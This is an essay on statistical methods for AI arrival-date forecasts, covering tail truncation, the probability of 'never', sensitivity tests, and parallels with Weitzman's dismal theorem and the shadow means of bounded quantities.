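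*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* includes an adjustment that shortens the tail of takeoff lengths. Brendan, another forecaster in the group, thought the model's slowest takeoffs were too slow because it leaves out the automation of chip design and production. He therefore capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. A takeoff that lasts a century in the model keeps that length in only a quarter of cases. He adjusted the coding milestone in the opposite direction, lowering the chance of arrival by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, which roughly doubles the chance of a later date. Readers who saw only the final curve would not be able to see either change.

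Ranges this wide seem to me to fit the evidence, to the extent that well-informed people have disagreed about the dates for years and few forecasters have good grounds to be far more certain than their peers.

The range of one person's forecast differs from the spread between people's forecasts. In a survey, most medians can fall within five years of each other even if individual forecasts each span a century.

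### A form for reporting a forecast

Most people hear a named year as a deadline and will treat the forecast as wrong when the year passes. A short table avoids this and takes little more space. The table below covers the two older models, with Davidson's probabilities for 2030 and 2050 interpolated between the published percentiles.

| | Cotra (2020) | Davidson (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Training run for transformative AI is affordable | AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks |
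| By 2030 | 8% | about 11% |
| By 2050 | 47% | about 60% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 89% |
| Median | 2052 | 2043 |
| Not by 2100 | 22% | 11% |
| Never-mass, included in the row above | 10% | 4% |
| Main conditions | Affordability stands in for arrival | No delays in deployment, no unusual effort to slow down |

Probabilities for fixed years are the most useful rows because every forecast has them. The five model-based forecasts in Epoch AI's review have medians of 2052, 2064, after 2100 (twice) and after 3000, which can't be averaged. Their probabilities of arrival by 2050 range from 8% to 47%, and Epoch AI's weighted average is 27%.

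Reporting the probability of "never" in a separate row lets readers substitute their own estimate. To change it from p to p′, they multiply the probability for every year by (1 − p′) / (1 − p). Replacing Davidson's 4% with Cotra's 10% lowers the chance of full automation before 2100 from 89% to 83% and moves the median two or three years later. This input therefore explains part of the ten-year gap between the two models' medians.

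The conditions need their own row because even the forecasters can lose track of them. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports that the AI Futures Project's supplementary materials had implied that its dates allowed for a slowdown, while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none. The project then settled on assuming no slowdown, so a reader who expects regulation to slow AI down has to adjust the published dates for that delay and for any chance of a permanent ban.

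### Decisions without a mean

A decision doesn't require an average arrival date. It requires an estimate of how good each option would be if AI arrived in a given year, after the horizon, or never:

value of an option = sum over years of P(year) × V(year) + P(late) × V(late) + p × V(never)

This total is finite as long as the values themselves have a limit, even when the average date is infinite.

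A funder in 2026 might be choosing between a project that produces results within a year and one that takes about five years. Kokotajlo's 2026 distribution implies the probabilities below for successive American presidential terms. The values are invented, and p is the unknown part of the last 24% that belongs to "never".

| AI arrives | Probability | Value of quick project | Value of slow project |
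|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 5 | 0 |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 4 | 4 |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 3 | 8 |
| Later | 24% − p | 2 | 10 |
| Never | p | 1 | 2 |

The median falls in the second row, where the projects are equally good, so a funder who plans for the median year has no basis for choosing. Over the whole distribution, the quick project is worth 3.67 − p and the slow one 4.84 − 8p. The slow project is better only if the never-mass, p, is below about 17%. The choice therefore depends on the split between "late" and "never", although that split has no effect on any date before 2037.

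Some funders think work aimed at early arrival deserves extra weight, because fewer people now do it and a sudden arrival would be more dangerous. That extra weight belongs in the values assigned to projects rather than in the probabilities. If the quick project is worth 10 instead of 5 when AI arrives before 2029, its total rises to 5.07 − p, and it beats the slow project whatever the probability of "never". Shifting the probabilities towards early dates could produce the same choice, but it would also distort every other decision based on the forecast.

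Costs that continue until AI arrives need more care, because any never-mass makes their expected total infinite unless future costs are discounted. At a discount rate of 3% a year, paying for a $1 million-a-year team forever costs about $33 million in present terms, so a never-mass of 10% adds about $3.3 million to the expected cost.

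## Testing how much a forecast depends on where it was cut

Part of any forecast comes from evidence, and part from the places where the modeller cut the inputs off. Moving the cuts shows how large the second part is:

1. Record how much probability the original distribution had beyond each limit.
2. Move one limit and keep everything else fixed. Two to four OOMs is a reasonable move for a training requirement, and a factor of two for a growth rate.
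3. At each position, run the model with the tail truncated, clipped and sent to "never".
4. Compare the chance of arrival by several fixed years, the median, the 90th percentile and the share with no date.

The table does this for the worked example, where the requirement has a median of 10³³ FLOP and a standard deviation of 4 OOMs.

| Upper limit (FLOP) | 10³⁵ | 10³⁷ | 10³⁹ | 10⁴¹ | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
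| Probability beyond the limit | 31% | 16% | 7% | 2% | 0% |
| Median, truncated | 2035 | 2038 | 2043 | 2045 | 2046 |
| 90th percentile, truncated | 2058 | 2074 | 2086 | 2093 | 2097 |
| Arrival by 2040, truncated | 64% | 52% | 47% | 45% | 44% |
| Arrival by 2100, truncated | 100% | 100% | 98% | 93% | 91% |
| Arrival by 2100, clipped | 100% | 100% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Arrival by 2100, sent to "never" | 69% | 84% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

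With clipping or "never", the median is 2046 and the chance of arrival by 2040 is 44% for every limit in the table. With truncation, raising the limit from 10³⁷ to 10⁴¹ FLOP moves the median from 2038 to 2045. This would show a modeller who had published 2038 that most of the gap between that date and the uncut one came from truncation.

A cut that removes a share r of the probability can't move any point on the cumulative curve by more than r, so the second row of the table often makes the rest unnecessary. Truncation raises a cumulative probability F below the limit to F / (1 − r), a gain of F × r / (1 − r). F is at most 1 − r there, so the gain is at most r. Clipping and "never" change only the part of the curve above the limit, which contains only r of the probability. A limit of 10⁴¹ FLOP can therefore change the chance of arrival by any given year by at most 2.3 percentage points.

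Dates have no such guarantee, because the number of years a percentile moves depends on how steep the curve is there. After truncation, the new median is the old percentile 50 × (1 − r). With the limit at 10⁴¹ FLOP, the new median is roughly the old 49th percentile, which is one year earlier. The new 90th percentile is the old 88th, which is four years earlier because the curve is flatter there.

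### Several inputs at once

When a model has several inputs, r is the share of runs in which at least one draw crosses a limit. For example, removing 5% from each of ten independent inputs gives an r of about 40%. The simplest way to measure r is to draw from the uncut distributions and count the runs that cross a limit.

A modeller who saves every draw can test tighter truncation limits by deleting the runs that cross them, but looser limits need new draws. Reusing the same random numbers in each version helps, because with 10,000 independent runs a probability near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point, which could hide a small effect.

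Davidson's three-point ranges need a different test, because moving an outer value stretches that whole half of the distribution. Suppose the three values for the gap between partial and full automation are 1, 4 and 8 OOMs. Raising the top value from 8 to 10 moves the 75th percentile from 6 to 7, even though there is no new evidence about gaps of that size. Adding a small tail beyond 8, with perhaps 5% of the probability, tests the upper bound while changing the middle of the distribution much less.

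A ceiling on supply doesn't remove probability from any input, so the first step of the procedure misses it. The modeller should instead count the runs in which supply hits its ceiling without meeting the requirement. In the worked example, raising the ceiling from 10³⁵ to 10³⁷ FLOP raises the chance of arrival by 2100 from 69% to 84%, while the median stays at 2046.

### Warning signs

Several symptoms suggest that a limit is affecting the results, even if nobody has documented one:

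- Many runs share exactly the same value. A spike in the first year usually means that the model accepted requirements below present supply, and a spike later on usually means clipping.
- The cumulative curve reaches exactly 100%. An uncut normal curve never quite does.
- A histogram of the draws ends while it is still tall. With a limit of 10³⁷ FLOP, the curve is at 61% of its peak height where it stops. With 10⁴¹, it is at 14%.
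- The mean keeps rising as the modeller extends the horizon or adds runs, while the median settles down.
- A measured value falls outside an input's range, as may have happened when effective compute grew faster than Davidson's inputs allowed.

The most serious problem with truncating a forecast is that new data cannot restore values outside the chosen range. Each of those values has a probability of zero, and Bayesian updating multiplies that zero by the likelihood of the evidence, so it stays zero until somebody replaces the range.

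The other signs can be harmless. For example, a spike at a limit is correct if a fallback method would certainly work at that level of compute. But the modeller should be able to explain what the spike represents.

### Moving the whole distribution

Shifting every value of an input tests how much the forecast depends on the evidence for that input's central values, and it usually changes the forecast more than moving a limit does. In the worked example, raising every requirement by two OOMs moves the untruncated median from 2046 to 2066 and lowers the chance of arrival by 2040 from 44% to 26%. Raising only the truncation limit by two OOMs, from 10³⁷ to 10³⁹ FLOP, moves the truncated median by about five years.

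Davidson's second simulation made a shift of this kind by lowering the median requirement from about 10³⁶ FLOP to about 10³¹. This moved the median date a decade earlier and raised the chance of full automation before 2030 from about 11% to about 28%. Removing the 4% probability of "never" from the main run would have moved its median by only about a year.

Lowering the requirement also raised the estimated chance of a fast takeoff. Davidson gave a 50% chance of a takeoff shorter than three years and an 80% chance of one shorter than ten. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* puts those chances at about 70% and 90% with the lower requirement.

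The 99th percentile, however, stayed beyond 2100 in both simulations, as it had to if the second one kept the 4% probability of "never". A large shift in the middle of the distribution can therefore leave the probability of "never" untested.

### The dismal theorem

Climate economists have long argued about cutting the tail of climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3°C but couldn't exclude values well above 4.5°C. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, averaged 22 studies and got a chance of roughly 5% for more than 7°C and 1% for more than 10°C. He noted that this average was biased downwards because one IPCC chart had cut every study off at 10°C, giving higher values zero probability.

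Weitzman then asked how much people today would give up to provide one certain unit of consumption in about two centuries:

price = β × E[C^(−η)]

Here C is future consumption relative to today's, β is a discount for waiting, η measures aversion to risk, and E is the average over all outcomes. If η is 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 10,000 times as much to people living on 1% of today's consumption as it is to us.

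As outcomes get worse, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. The average, and so the price, is finite only if the probability of those outcomes falls fast enough to offset that growth. If forecasters knew the spread of a normal distribution, it would meet this condition. In practice they have to estimate the spread from limited data, which turns the normal curve into a Student's t. Its tail shrinks only as a power of the severity, which is too slow, so the price is infinite for any finite amount of data.

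Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Nordhaus (2010) describes it as an indefinitely large expected loss from unlikely but very harmful events.

An infinite price is useless for policy, so Weitzman set a floor under consumption, based on how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. Valuing survival at 100 times annual consumption per person puts the floor at about 1% of today's level, and valuing it at 1,000 times lowers the floor to about 0.1%. If the chance of reaching the floor were one in 10,000 in both cases, that outcome would add 1 to the average with the 1% floor and 100 with the 0.1% floor.

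Any floor or cut-off removes the infinity in this way, but Weitzman argued that the answer then depends on where the analyst puts it. If the tail is thin, the analyst can find a point beyond which it has no important effect on the answer, but such a point may not exist if the tail is fat.

### What the cut was worth in practice

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey by Conte and Kelly (2021), describes two further replies. Nordhaus argued that if climate sensitivity were extremely high, temperatures would rise so fast over the next 50 years that society could still change course. Robert Pindyck put a maximum on the value of an extra unit of consumption, and found cases in which a thin-tailed distribution then justified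 more spending than a fat-tailed one. The result still depends on this maximum, which takes the place of a cut in the distribution.

Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities. That seems the right emphasis, because the infinite result comes from outcomes that could never happen. *Climate Response Uncertainty and the Expected Benefits of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reductions* (Newbold and Daigneault, 2008) showed this by changing the cutoff. Newbold and Daigneault took three curves with the same median (3°C) and the same 95th percentile (10°C) and calculated the price of a guaranteed unit of consumption a century ahead. The price was 0.0196 when they ignored the uncertainty.

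With an upper limit of 10,000°C, a thin-tailed gamma curve also gave a price of 0.0196. A lognormal curve gave 8 × 10⁴⁰, and a fatter-tailed curve based on climate feedbacks gave 5 × 10⁶⁴. With a limit of 50°C, the lognormal and feedback curves both gave prices within 1% of 0.0196. Uncertainty added 20% to the price only when the limit reached nearly 450°C for the feedback curve and nearly 3,000°C for the lognormal.

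The example assumed very mild damages, which weakens the support it gives the critics. Its formula implies that 50°C of warming would cost only about a third of consumption. In a second model, Newbold and Daigneault assumed that 10°C would cost half of GDP. Allowing for uncertainty then made society willing to pay 15 to 20 times as much to avoid the warming.

This increase appeared only when they averaged the distributions from different studies. Multiplying the distributions, as if each study had independent data, removed most of the tail and made the effect negligible. People who combine AI forecasts face the same choice. Averaging keeps one forecaster's long tail, while multiplying nearly removes it unless the other forecasters share it.

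Costello and colleagues (2010) truncated climate sensitivity at limits from 20°C to 50°C. Conte and Kelly report that willingness to pay to eliminate all damage stayed between 3% and 5% of consumption, assuming that 11°C of warming would cost 20% of GDP. With greater damages and more aversion to risk, willingness to pay reached about 10% with a limit of 45°C. Weitzman thought that warming of 10°C to 20°C would effectively destroy the planet as we know it. On that view, the choice between a 20°C and a 50°C limit matters much less than the losses assumed at 15°C.

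A tail can also look thin because someone capped the inputs. Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, ran three climate-economy models 100,000 times each and examined the largest estimates of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They measured how fast the tail shrinks with an index α:

chance of exceeding x ∝ x^(−α), for large x

The average exists only if α is above 1. Averaging the runs can't test this, because any finite set of runs has a finite average. In the FUND model, α was about 0.6 when the discount rate for time alone was 1% a year, and about 3.5 when it was 3%. The other two models, DICE and PAGE, had thin tails throughout. But Anthoff and Tol attribute PAGE's very thin far tail to its inputs, which are drawn from triangular distributions with a fixed minimum and maximum. If a timeline modeller bounds every input, a well-behaved output may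 likewise only reflect those bounds.

### When the maximum is real but very distant

Some quantities have a definite maximum far above any value observed. A pandemic can't kill more people than are alive, but recorded death tolls are so far below that limit that they look unbounded. A statistician who fits a power law to them may conclude that the average is infinite, which is impossible for a bounded quantity.

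Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, solve this by stretching the scale. If y is the quantity, L its minimum and H its maximum, they define:

z = L − H × ln((H − y) / (H − L))

When y is far below the maximum H, z is almost equal to y, and as y approaches H, z goes to infinity. The statistician can therefore fit an unbounded power-law tail to z with standard methods and then convert it back to y. The average of y is finite, and Taleb and Cirillo call it the "shadow mean" because it can't be seen from the data alone.

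Suppose that L is zero and the chance of exceeding z is (1 + z)^(−1/2). This tail is so fat that z has no finite mean. The table compares the shadow mean with simpler treatments for two values of H.

| | H = 10,000 | H = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, any treatment | about 3 | about 3 |
| Mean, truncated at H | 99 | 999 |
| Mean, clipped at H | 198 | 1,998 |
| Shadow mean | 175 | 1,770 |

Taleb and Cirillo prefer their method because truncation makes the probability drop abruptly to zero at the maximum, H. They also say that truncation gives a higher mean than their method does, but in this example, where both use the same tail, it gives a lower one. Fitting a truncated curve to data would also change the estimated tail, which may explain the difference. All three means grow tenfold when H grows a hundredfold, so the method is only as reliable as the value used for H.

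The maximum for a pandemic is easy to find, and *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) uses the world's population, 7.7 billion. The training requirement has no equally clear maximum, since proposals run from about 10⁴⁰ to 10⁶⁰ FLOP, and an arrival date has no last possible year. In AI forecasting, the method therefore suits losses, such as deaths or destroyed wealth, better than compute or dates.

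### Arrival dates and expected losses

The guarantee for cumulative probabilities is a special case of a rule that also covers losses. Let V be the value of each outcome. If a cut moves a share r of the probability, then:

change in the average of V ≤ r × (highest V − lowest V)

For the chance of arrival by 2050, V is 1 if AI has arrived by then and 0 if it hasn't, so the change is at most r. In the dismal theorem, V has no limit, so even a tiny r can change the average by any amount. A small cut therefore has little effect on a forecast like "40% by 2050", but it can greatly change an expected loss if the worst loss is much larger than the others.

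An average waiting time behaves like a loss here. The fat tail in climate sensitivity comes from dividing by a number that may be close to zero, and a waiting time also has such a divisor, since it is the gap in OOMs divided by the yearly growth. Suppose the gap is 10 OOMs and growth is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 OOM a year. The median wait is 20 years and the average is infinite. The average becomes 47 years if the modeller excludes growth below 0.01 OOMs a year, and 69 years if the modeller excludes only growth below 0.001. The median stays at about 20 years in both cases.

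In AI forecasting, the largest losses may well come from early arrival, when society has had the least time to prepare. If there is a 2% chance of arrival before 2028 with a loss of 1,000 units, and the loss is 10 units in every other case, the expected loss is 29.8 units. A lower limit at 2028 removes the early 2% and reduces the expected loss to 10, although no point on the cumulative curve moves by more than two percentage points. Anyone using a forecast for a decision like this should test the lower limit before the upper one.
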